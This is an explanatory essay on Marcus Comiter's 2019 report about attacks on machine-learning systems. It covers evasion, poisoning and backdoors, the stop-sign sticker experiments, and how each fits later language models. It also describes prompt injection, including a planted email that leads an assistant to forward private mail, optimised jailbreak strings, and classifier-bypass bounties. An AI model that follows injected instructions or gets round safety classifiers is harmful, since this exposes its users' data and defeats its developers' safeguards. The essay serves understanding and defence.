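# Marcus Comiter's "Attacking Artificial Intelligence" and AI security as a policy problem

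## Marcus Comiter, his 2019 report and the two kinds of attack it describes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and how to build systems that withstand such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the field back through work on spam filters in 2004 to a 1988 paper. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, the software behind most modern image recognition.

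Comiter wrote *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to explain this research to policymakers. At the time, the research was, in his words, the concern of "a tiny subfield of yet another subfield" of computer science. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center at Harvard Kennedy School, published the report in August 2019. It has five parts: how the attacks work, which parts of society they threaten, how they compare with ordinary cyberattacks, what governments should require, and how to enforce it. Comiter's central claim is that the attacks exploit limits in the learning algorithms and do not depend on programmers' mistakes, so the usual cybersecurity tools do not deal with them. He proposes a set of required practices that he calls AI security compliance.

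When the report appeared, Comiter was a computer scientist and doctoral candidate at Harvard and a non-resident fellow at the Belfer Center. He had earned his undergraduate degree at Harvard in computer science and statistics. The report's author note lists his research fields as machine learning, computer and wireless networking, and security. He had worked in the security and microarchitecture groups at Intel Research Labs and had been a fellow at US Ignite, a Washington nonprofit that promotes new network applications.

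*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019), a technical paper from the same year, deals with the related problem of how the owner of a neural network can trust an answer computed on someone else's machine. The machine's operator might return a made-up or old answer to save effort, or might alter the answer maliciously. CheckNet combines two checks. The first computes one short code from the input and another from the output, and tests whether they match. The second spreads redundant copies of the answer across the output in an arrangement only the owner knows, so an operator who tampers with one copy will probably leave it in conflict with the rest. On two image-recognition networks, the method scored between 0.87 and 0.99 at detecting cheating, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did worst when the operator returned a genuine answer to a different input.

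Comiter had written on policy before. The programme of the Petrie-Flom Center's *2016 Annual Conference* (2016) at Harvard Law School lists him as the speaker on data policy for internet-connected healthcare devices. *Data Policy for Internet of Things Healthcare Devices* (2018), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on big data and health law, has the same title and subtitle as his talk.

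### How a model learns from examples

To build software that recognises stop signs, engineers collect hundreds or thousands of pictures of stop signs and run a learning algorithm over them, rather than writing out rules for what a stop sign looks like. The algorithm extracts patterns of pixels that the pictures have in common, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the four letters, and stores them as numbers in a file, which is the model. When a camera supplies a new picture, the software uses the model to test whether the picture contains the same patterns. If it does, the software outputs "stop sign". If the picture better fits the patterns for some other object, the software outputs that object's name.

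The examples are the model's only source of knowledge, so anyone who can corrupt the examples can corrupt the model. The model also learns only an association between certain patterns and a label, without any concept of a stop sign. Even if it labels almost every ordinary stop sign correctly, a small change in the right place can break that association. Comiter points out that a person who had never seen graffiti, by contrast, would still recognise a defaced stop sign and would certainly not take it for a green light.

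### What counts as an AI attack

Comiter defines an AI attack as the "purposeful manipulation of an AI system" to make it malfunction. He divides these attacks into two kinds. In an input attack, the attacker alters what goes into a finished system so that the output serves the attacker's purpose. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the process of building the system so that it is flawed from the start.

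Comiter explains the difference between input attacks and poisoning attacks with a story from the Second World War. Before D-Day, the Allies set up painted inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais. German analysts identified military equipment by matching shapes in aerial photographs to known ones, and they took the tanks for an invasion force. This deception corresponds to an input attack. A poisoning attack would have meant hypnotising the analysts to shut their eyes whenever anything valuable came into view.

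Comiter names three aims an attacker may have. The first is to cause damage, for example by making a self-driving car ignore a stop sign and crash. The second is to hide something, such as terrorist propaganda that a social network's filter would otherwise block. The third is to degrade faith in a system, for example by making a security camera treat stray cats and blowing trees as intruders until the operators, tired of false alarms, switch it off. These aims can overlap, since the attacker in the camera example wants the system off so that a real intruder can walk past. Comiter also recognizes that an attack may be justified, as people living under an autocratic government might attack its surveillance systems to protect themselves.

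The term "AI attack" is Comiter's own. Within weeks, Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected to it in the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019). Wilson called the report "pretty decent" and the problems in it "very real". His one quibble was that the cybersecurity community calls these attacks "adversarial learning", so a reader who looks up "AI attack" will miss the academic literature.

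That is a fair complaint about a report for newcomers, because they would miss a large literature, which Vassilev and colleagues put at more than 11,000 references between 2021 and July 2024. Comiter's footnotes do lead to the research papers, so the problem mainly affects readers who remember the phrase and skip the notes. Anyone searching today will find that researchers usually call an input attack "evasion" but, like Comiter, use the word "poisoning". Wilson also recommended a Northeastern colleague, Alina Oprea, as the local expert, and she later co-wrote the NIST taxonomy.

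### Input attacks

Comiter sorts input attacks by perceivability and format. Perceivability is whether people can notice the change to the input. Format is whether the attacker alters a physical object, which a camera or microphone must then capture, or a digital file that goes straight into the system. The examples below are all his.

| | Physical object | Digital file |
|---|---|---|
| **People can perceive the change** | A few pieces of tape on a stop sign, which the system then labels a green light | Glasses superimposed on a photograph of a celebrity |
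| **People cannot perceive the change** | A 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern makes the system label it a rifle | Faint noise across a photograph of a panda, which the system then labels a monkey |

An attacker's choice among these depends on the setting. Digital files allow the finest changes, because the attacker can adjust each pixel and no camera blurs the result. Physical objects often need coarser marks that a camera can still pick up. A visible mark may still work because people ignore it, as they ignore graffiti and wear, or because it looks innocent, like a logo on a T-shirt. Sound counts as physical too. A tone too high for people to hear can still reach a voice assistant's microphone.

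The perceivability axis is less tidy than it looks in the table. Anyone can see the turtle's pattern, but people don't recognize it as an attack because it blends with the ordinary markings of a shell. Much the same is true of the T-shirt logo, which Comiter puts among the perceivable attacks. A person can perceive a change without suspecting an attack, so whether a guard or a content moderator catches one depends on whether the change looks suspicious.

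How hard an input attack is to construct depends on what the attacker has. An attacker with the model itself is best placed, and can use standard optimisation methods to calculate which small change will produce the wrong output. That is a less exotic situation than it sounds. The Belfer Center report points out that researchers and companies often release models for anyone to use, and that a model is in any case a file that a thief can copy. (Comiter is wrong on one detail here. He describes generative adversarial networks as a method created to exploit weaknesses in AI models, when their purpose is to generate new data resembling a training set.)

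An attacker who lacks the model but has its training data can train a copy, develop an attack on the copy and use it on the original. Such attacks often work on both models, and a similar dataset will do if the attacker can't get the original data. An attacker with neither the model nor the data may still be able to send inputs to the system and study the outputs, since many companies sell this access as a service. The attacker at the bottom of Comiter's scale has none of these advantages and proceeds by trial and error, for example by uploading altered versions of a banned image until one stays up.

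Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar range, from "white-box" attackers who know everything about a system, through "gray-box" attackers who know part of it, to "black-box" attackers who can only query it. Their account suggests that the lowest two steps of Comiter's scale are closer than he makes them. A person who watches whether a filter removes an image is still getting a yes-or-no output from it. Researchers have built attacks that work with only this kind of output, and recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. A company that hides its model's detailed scores therefore slows attackers but does not rule out an attack.

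### Poisoning attacks

In the Belfer Center report, Comiter illustrates poisoning with a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and keep out Bob. Before training, an attacker replaces some of the pictures labeled "Alice" with pictures of Bob. The algorithm learns what Alice looks like only from the pictures with her label, so the finished model identifies Bob as Alice and the door opens for him, without anyone having to tamper with the lock after installation.

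An adversary can also do this without altering a stored dataset. If it knows how an organisation gathers data, it can change what the organisation records. For example, an army that expects the enemy to train a detection system on footage of its vehicles could move or disguise them when they are filmed. The dataset would be misleading even though every recording was authentic and securely stored. Comiter concludes that organisations can no longer treat data as a plain record of the world and collect as much as they can.

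An attacker can also target the learning algorithm. Comiter's example is federated learning, a method that protects privacy by keeping personal data on users' devices. Each user's phone trains a small model on that user's data, and a central server combines the small models into one. An attacker who controls a phone controls both the data and the training on it, and can send back a contribution that damages the combined model or plants a hidden flaw in it.

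The last target is the model file. Someone who breaks into the computer that holds a properly trained model can alter or replace the file, and careful checks on the training data will not reveal the change. Comiter's own definition fits this case poorly, because it places poisoning during training and the file can be replaced long afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues' glossary also assigns poisoning to the training stage, yet their "model poisoning" includes direct changes to a trained model. It would be more accurate to define poisoning as an attack that changes the model, which an input attack does not.

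Many poisoning attacks are meant to plant a backdoor, a flaw that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. Bob needs only his own face to get through Alice's door, so his entry is not a backdoor in this sense. A backdoored version of the lock would work normally until someone arrived wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, then admit that person as Alice. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face-recognition systems. Such attacks usually combine Comiter's two kinds, because the attacker must influence the training data to plant the flaw and then control an input to set it off. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both.

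### Hard cases

Comiter's own research describes an attack that fits neither of his two kinds. In a paper he wrote with colleagues, a hostile operator runs a sound model on a genuine input and then changes the answer. This is purposeful manipulation that makes an AI system malfunction, but it alters neither the input nor the model.

Prompt injection is a bigger test, because it concerns the language models that have spread since 2019. An attacker places instructions in text or images that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's instructions. In the indirect form, a third party puts the instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will process for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a malicious email that can make a model inside an email program forward private mail to the attacker. In the direct form,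 the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer.

This is an input attack by Comiter's wording, since the attacker manipulates the system's input to get an output that serves them. But his explanation of why input attacks work fits it poorly. Tape on a stop sign works because the model misclassifies the sign, whereas a model that forwards the mail has processed the sentence correctly. The fault is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, with no reliable way to keep them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old fault in which a database runs commands typed into an ordinary form. Other attacks on language models do resemble the panda example. Researchers use optimisation to find strings of characters that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse,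 and a string found on one model can work on others.

Prompt injection can fall almost anywhere on Comiter's two axes. It is usually digital, though printed words in front of a camera would make it physical. The instructions may be in plain English, in a hidden part of a web page, or in an encoding that few people can read. Perceivability is also less useful to a defender than it was for road signs, because a person who asks an assistant to summarise a page may never open it. It is more useful to know who controls the text, which Comiter's axes do not cover.

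Direct attacks do not fit his list of aims well either. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce material that its developer has tried to block. The user may want only the output, not to cause a crash, evade a detector or discredit the system. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the property the attacker violates: integrity (the system gives wrong results), availability (other people cannot use it) or privacy. For generative systems, they add misuse as a category.

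Comiter's definition is too narrow to cover attacks on privacy. An attacker can send a model enough queries to reconstruct much of how it works, or to learn whether a particular person's record was in its training data, which would reveal that person's illness if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Language models have also completed well-chosen prompts with email addresses and phone numbers from their training text. None of this requires a malfunction, since the model may leak the information while answering every query as its designers intended. Comiter does discuss stolen models and datasets, but as materials for a later input attack. Vassilev and colleagues agree that theft of a model is often a step toward something else, but they also count the loss of confidential information as a harm in itself, which better fits the case of a patient whose record has leaked.

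Comiter's definition requires a purposeful attacker, which excludes many other failures. He cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to detect a person in the road, and remarks that an attack would have looked exactly the same. By his definition, the crash was an accident and not an AI attack. The definition also excludes a model that misbehaves by itself. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. An operator may not be able to apply this distinction to a failed system because, according to Comiter, people understand so little of what happens inside a neural network that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell a model under attack from one that is just doing a bad job.

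## Why Comiter says these weaknesses cannot be patched

An operator who cannot tell an attack from an ordinary failure will also struggle to repair the system. In the Belfer Center report, Comiter uses this point in a larger argument, based on four premises, that nobody can patch these weaknesses the way a software company patches a bug.

- Models learn brittle patterns, which a small change in the right place can break.
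- Models depend wholly on their data, so whoever corrupts the data corrupts the model.
- Models are black boxes. Engineers can see what goes into a neural network and what comes out, but not why. This makes it hard to audit a model for hidden flaws or to find out why its patterns are brittle.
- Training data is finite, while an attacker can invent endless variations. A dataset may show stop signs in sun, shade and darkness, but it cannot show every way of putting tape on one.

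Comiter concludes that the weaknesses are not bugs, since no programmer made a mistake. An attacker can fool even a model trained to exacting standards on untampered data. He writes that among the leading methods "there is currently no concept of an 'unattackable' AI system".

Some of these premises support Comiter's conclusion better than others. Dependence on data explains poisoning, but not the tape on the stop sign, which works against a model with clean data. The contrast between finite data and infinite variations proves little by itself, because a learner can often work out a general rule from limited examples. A child who has practised a few hundred sums can add numbers she has never seen. Endless variations help an attacker only if the model gets some of them wrong, so this argument depends on the premise that models are brittle. As for black boxes, even a completely transparent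 model can be easy to attack.

### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the source of Comiter's panda example, explains the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Such a model might output "stop sign" whenever the total is above zero.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes act in the same direction, so together they lower it by 1. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer labels it a stop sign, although no pixel has changed by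 more than one per cent of its range.

In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The effect on the score grows with n, but ε, which is all a person could notice, stays the same. Random noise of the same strength does much less because most of its effects on the score cancel out. In this example, it would typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as the attack.

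Goodfellow and colleagues also tried this on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, which still left the digits readable. The model has one weight per pixel, and anyone can print out the weights and inspect them. Comiter correctly notes that regression models such as this one are easier to understand than neural networks, but understanding this model would not have protected it.

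Neural networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers deliberately make networks behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test that contradicted this, in which the networks behaved less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews the competing explanations, including one closer to Comiter's, in which models rely on features that predict the right label but can be destroyed by a small change.

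Whatever the cause, the attack is easy to reproduce. Lohn (2020) did so with openly published techniques and free computing in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A common image-recognition model labeled a photograph of a university building a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn altered the photograph in ways people would hardly notice, the model labeled the building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The brittleness is real, but its cause is still disputed. If it comes from a particular way of designing networks, it may not be inherent, because a different design might remove it.

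### Three meanings of "cannot be patched"

The claim that these weaknesses cannot be patched could mean that nobody knows a complete fix, that no complete fix is possible, or that nothing useful can be done. Comiter shifts between these meanings. In his more careful statements, he writes that the limitations "currently cannot be fixed", that they are a fact of life "at least for the foreseeable future", and that researchers may in time find a "technical silver bullet". These statements allow for a fix that nobody has found yet. Elsewhere he calls the vulnerability permanent and writes that there is "by definition, no way to protect" against it, but he doesn't offer the proof of impossibility that this stronger claim requires.

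Neural networks may also not be vulnerable by nature. Goodfellow and colleagues point to a theorem that a large enough network can represent any function as accurately as one likes, including functions that resist small changes to their input. A resistant network can therefore exist in principle, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it, and Comiter may still be right that nobody knows how to build one.

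Comiter clearly thinks partial protection is worth having, since he asks governments to fund research on "hardening" models even if complete protection proves impossible. He compares this to address space layout randomisation, which loads a program's parts at unpredictable places in memory. It made some common and easy attacks on software much harder, though it did not end attacks altogether. He wants government funding to follow the example of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. He also wants funders to make every AI research project discuss the vulnerabilities it introduces. The compliance program he builds on these proposals also makes sense only if partial protection is worthwhile.

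### Ordinary software is never fully patched either

Someone might object that Comiter makes ordinary cybersecurity look better than it is. Malwarebytes, a security company, points out that a researcher first documented SQL injection in 1998 and that attackers were still using it 27 years later. Ordinary flaws also don't all come from programmers' mistakes. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, AI and legal experts, uses a standard definition of a vulnerability that covers design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. Under that definition, having vulnerabilities that aren't bugs does not distinguish AI from other software. Comiter himself concedes that regulators don't expect companies to protect against every ordinary cyberattack.

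The objection narrows Comiter's contrast between ordinary software and AI but doesn't remove it. A developer who finds an SQL injection vulnerability on a website can fix it completely, and the problem persists because many developers don't. A model's developer may have no equivalent fix. According to Musser and colleagues, a "patch" may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may not be feasible at all. They expect companies to leave systems with known weaknesses online and concentrate on limiting the damage.

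It can even be unclear what counts as a weakness. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make a face-recognition system less reliable. That person may be trying to fool the system or may just be wearing sunglasses because it is sunny. Comiter similarly says that ordinary vulnerabilities have clear definitions, even if they are hard to find.

### What partial defences achieve

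One long-standing defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate under one kind of attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still highly confident in its wrong answers, so its confidence gave no useful warning. A certified defence is stricter because it comes with a proof that, for a given input, no change below a stated size will alter the output. Such a proof covers infinitely many variations, which directly addresses Comiter's point about finite data. But it doesn't cover larger changes, and a strip of tape alters a few pixels much more than faint noise does.

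In 2020, Lohn judged that defenders were losing and that new defences would give only a short-term advantage. He put more hope in the system around the model. If tape makes a car's camera misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the car may still brake because its radar detects crossing traffic, or because its designers programmed it not to cross blind intersections at speed. Comiter's argument concerns the model, which can be fooled without causing a crash. Lohn adds that attackers can sometimes defeat several components or find one on which everything depends, so extra safeguards make attacks harder but not impossible.

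Language-model companies use the same approach. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that check for dangerous material, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It pays outsiders who find ways around them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find as many of these workarounds as all those outsiders combined, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October with an automated system. A company that can search this widely can fix many weaknesses before anyone else finds them, but the search can't establish that none are left.

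### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, three years after Comiter wrote, so it is a good test of whether his argument applies beyond image recognition. The NIST taxonomy compares it to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure is coming. A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can use a standard form of query that never runs a user's entry as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text before it, and has no built-in boundary between the two that a developer could enforce. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and he advises developers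 to aim to make attacks less likely and less harmful.

OpenAI agrees, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Atlas is a browser that can click and type for its user. OpenAI runs automated attacks on it so that it can find and patch weaknesses before outsiders exploit them, and expects this to "materially reduce real-world risk over time" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*).

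Recent models resist many prompt injection attacks but still fail some. In December 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reported that Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, failed against targeted attacks more than 30% of the time. By October 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection, which a third party plants (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The two companies' figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend.

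Even with a score of 97.13%, a patient attacker could succeed. If the score means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, and if attempts are independent, an attacker with 24 tries has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a company that watches for failed ones, as David C recommends, may catch the attacker first. Even so, 97.13% is not obviously good enough for software that can send a user's email.

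The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has not seen enough progress to change its assessment either. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that an OWASP researcher had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Two months later, Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it was still at the top of OWASP's list for language-model applications.

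David C's main advice is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do. He favors a simple rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to forward private messages, even if the email contained instructions to do so. This protects the user without making the model harder to fool. It also makes assistants much less useful, because people want them to read their mail and act on it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the rule's proponent accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

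Comiter's claim that nobody knows a complete fix has held up well, even for a technology he did not discuss. The NCSC and OpenAI go further than his evidence did by doubting that a complete fix will ever come. But they present this as a forecast, and both work mostly on defences that help.

### How black is the box?

Comiter wrote that it was difficult, "if not currently impossible", to tell whether someone had compromised a model. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have since made some progress on this problem. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

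The same post also supports Comiter. Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing.

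Other researchers are more optimistic. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post by testingthewaters (2026), summarises work by the company Goodfire, which found that most individual neurons in the models it studied have one identifiable function. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations made those models' predictions only slightly worse. The blogger cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for those companies' unpublished designs.

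An auditor also needs to know when an explanation is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An auditor using such a method might approve a backdoored model because of a plausible but false explanation. Auditing a model is therefore still "difficult," though "impossible" now looks too strong.

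### Does the argument need unintelligent machines?

Comiter writes in his conclusion that AI has "no knowledge, no thought, and no intelligence", but by late 2026, AI systems had proved major open theorems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Whether they think is a philosophical question, but it is hard to say that such work shows no intelligence. His related claim that models have no baseline knowledge fits a stop-sign detector much better than a language model trained on a huge range of text.

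Comiter's security argument does not depend on his remark about intelligence. The German analysts in his D-Day story had knowledge, thought and intelligence, but painted balloons still fooled them because they relied on shapes that an enemy could fake. OpenAI likewise compares prompt injection to scams, which work on clever people. Comiter needs to claim only that a system relies on cues an attacker can manipulate, which can be true even of a system that is very good at its job. The remark weakens his case because it could lead readers to assume that the problem will go away as models get smarter.

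### Disclosure and offensive use

A government agency that discovers a flaw in ordinary software must choose between telling the maker, who can then patch it, and keeping it secret for use against adversaries. Secrecy is risky because someone else may steal or rediscover the flaw. Comiter's example is EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a flaw that the US National Security Agency did not disclose. Attackers later used it in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

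Comiter argues in the Belfer Center report that AI attacks don't pose this dilemma. Everyone already knows that the systems are vulnerable, and nobody can patch them, so disclosure protects no one and an adversary will attack regardless of what the United States does. He concludes that the United States could use AI attacks as weapons, which he likens to radar jamming, but only if the adversary can already exploit the weakness effectively. If the adversary could not have developed the attack alone, the weapon might still leak and be used against its maker.

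Partial defences undermine this reasoning, because operators can use them to act on a warning. An operator who learns of a particular attack may be able to retrain the model against it, add another sensor, restrict what the system can do or take it out of service. Comiter moves too quickly from the general weakness, which is public, to the specific attack, which may be secret and valuable to whoever holds it. As defences improve, attacks also become harder to develop, so fewer adversaries will meet his condition and the old worry about leaks will apply more often.

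Comiter's case for building these weapons depends on defence being possible, because he argues that the US military could use what it learned from them to harden its own systems. If so, the same lessons would help allies and companies that run similar models, and officials would again have to decide whether to share them. He recognises a similar problem, which also depends on good defences existing, when he asks whether a government should publish one. Publishing it would protect the government's own companies but might also protect surveillance systems that dissidents are trying to evade.

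Lohn is more cautious about offensive use. He agrees that attacking an adversary's AI could be valuable and might discourage the adversary from fielding some AI weapons. But he finds that the benefits often do not outweigh the drawbacks, which include the risk of alienating the researchers who develop the technology and the public that relies on it. He suggests that the United States could instead lead by setting norms of restraint.

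## Which systems Comiter thought were at risk, and how practical the attacks are

In the Belfer Center report, Comiter picks out five areas that he thinks need attention first, each exposed to attack for its own reason: content filters, the military, law enforcement, commercial systems that replace human work, and civil society.

### Five exposed areas

Social networks use content filters because no human staff could check everything that people upload. Comiter notes that Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018, and that algorithms flagged 96% of them. He stresses that the filters' failures go unnoticed. A company usually finds out when someone steals a lot of data or shuts down its servers, but when a filter misses a terrorist recruiting video, the video appears on the site and nothing alerts the company.

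Armed forces have to expect the enemy to capture some of their equipment. The US Department of Defense wanted to run AI directly on drones and weapons, since a battlefield connection may be too poor to send data elsewhere for processing. An enemy who captures such a drone also gets its model and can look for attacks that work on it. Military datasets are expensive to build, so the services will want to share them, but an enemy who corrupted one shared dataset could poison every system trained on it. An enemy with a working attack may also save it for a critical moment, and until then the system would seem to work perfectly.

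Police forces have similar uses for AI but fewer defences. Most are small and buy finished products from various companies. Many have no classified networks or in-house security experts, and few buy enough to demand better protection from a supplier. Comiter suggests that the Department of Homeland Security could coordinate purchasing and security standards. He also imagines criminals fitting guns with "smart silencers" that make audio software attribute a shot to a different gun.

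Companies are using AI for work that people used to do, such as driving and checking identities at airports. Comiter argues that if each company builds its own system, an attack on one may not work on the rest, but the companies can't pool money and expertise for defence. If they all rent one system from a specialist, the specialist can afford better protection, but a successful attack works against every customer. He calls this second arrangement a monoculture and compares it to Western fears of relying on Huawei for telecommunications equipment. In 2019, carmakers mostly built their own systems, while many websites already rented content filters.

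Separate systems probably protect companies less than Comiter suggests, because an attack developed on one model often works on another. Language models have also moved many industries toward his second scenario, with many applications running on models from a few suppliers.

### The same glasses on a kidnapper and a Uighur

Civil society differs from the other four areas because Comiter wants some of the attacks there to succeed. China uses face recognition to track Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang, and researchers have shown that specially patterned glasses can make such systems fail. A Uighur could wear the glasses to avoid Chinese officials and protect her religious freedom, but they would endanger the public if a kidnapper wore them at a gas station while police searched thousands of video streams for him.

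Comiter argues that whether an attack is good or bad depends on who is evading whom, since the technique is the same in both cases. Encryption is "dual use" in the same way, because it hides the messages of dissidents and terrorists alike. He concludes that US policy may need to treat the same attack differently in different contexts. He also thinks human rights organisations should teach people about the benefits of such attacks, which could help them avoid government surveillance, much as Tor and other tools do online.

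The moral argument is sound, but the glasses may not be much help. Comiter calls them "universally successful" at degrading face recognition, but Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that an earlier test of such glasses took place in stable conditions, with little variation in pose, distance or lighting. All three vary in front of a street camera, and the glasses would have to work despite those changes. The wearer also can't test the glasses on the government's system first, and officers can stop anyone in strange multicoloured frames.

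### The deepfake analogy

Comiter expects sceptics to say that AI attacks take too much expertise to be a serious threat. He answers with an analogy to deepfakes, fake videos made with AI. The methods came from advanced research, but once someone had packaged them in an app, amateurs with ordinary computers used it to make fake celebrity pornography. Tools for constructing AI attacks already existed in 2019, and he thought turning them into a one-click app would be "a weekend project". A user could connect the app to a content filter's online interface and get back an altered image that the filter would let through. Comiter concludes that both hostile states and lone individuals will be able to carry out attacks.

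This is a reasonable answer to the objection about skill. But a deepfake is easier to make in another way, because its maker can watch the result and try again until it looks convincing. Someone who attacks a car has to fool a particular system, perhaps without having had access to it, at whatever angle and in whatever light the camera sees the object. Content filters fit the analogy better, since an attacker can upload one version after another. Language models fit Comiter's conclusion better still, though for a reason he did not give. A prompt injection can be a sentence of plain English, so the attacker may not need an app.

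### Tape on a stop sign

Comiter's report opens with a terrorist who needs only electrical tape and good walking shoes to turn stop signs into green lights for self-driving cars. At one quiet intersection this causes an accident, and at the largest intersections of major cities it brings the transportation system "to its knees". (Intersections of that size usually have traffic lights, not stop signs.)

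His source is the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, who built and attacked two classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. They trained one on 17 kinds of US road sign, and it labeled 91% of test images correctly. They trained the other on German road signs, with US stop signs added, and it labeled 95.7% correctly. The team used their full access to both models to calculate what marks to put on a stop sign and where. They included many views of the sign in the calculation so that the same marks would work at different distances and angles.

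In one version of the attack, the researchers covered the sign with a poster of a subtly altered stop sign. In the others, they put black and white stickers on a real sign. For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed it from a smartphone mounted on a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only when the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen.

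| Marks on the stop sign | Classifier | Intended wrong answer | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

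Comiter's reference to a "green light" is wrong, because both classifiers were trained only on road signs and could not output "green light". The attack is still no less worrying, since a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign might also drive straight through.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment didn't use a self-driving car. The researchers cropped each image by hand so that the classifier saw little except the sign. When they cropped more randomly, the stickers produced the intended speed limit about 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The US classifier was still wrong 90% of the time, and the German one 100% of the time.

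A real car has to find a sign before it can read it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran pictures and videos from Eykholt and colleagues through two standard detectors, programs that search a whole scene for objects. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones, but Eykholt's team soon extended its method to fool one of the two detectors.

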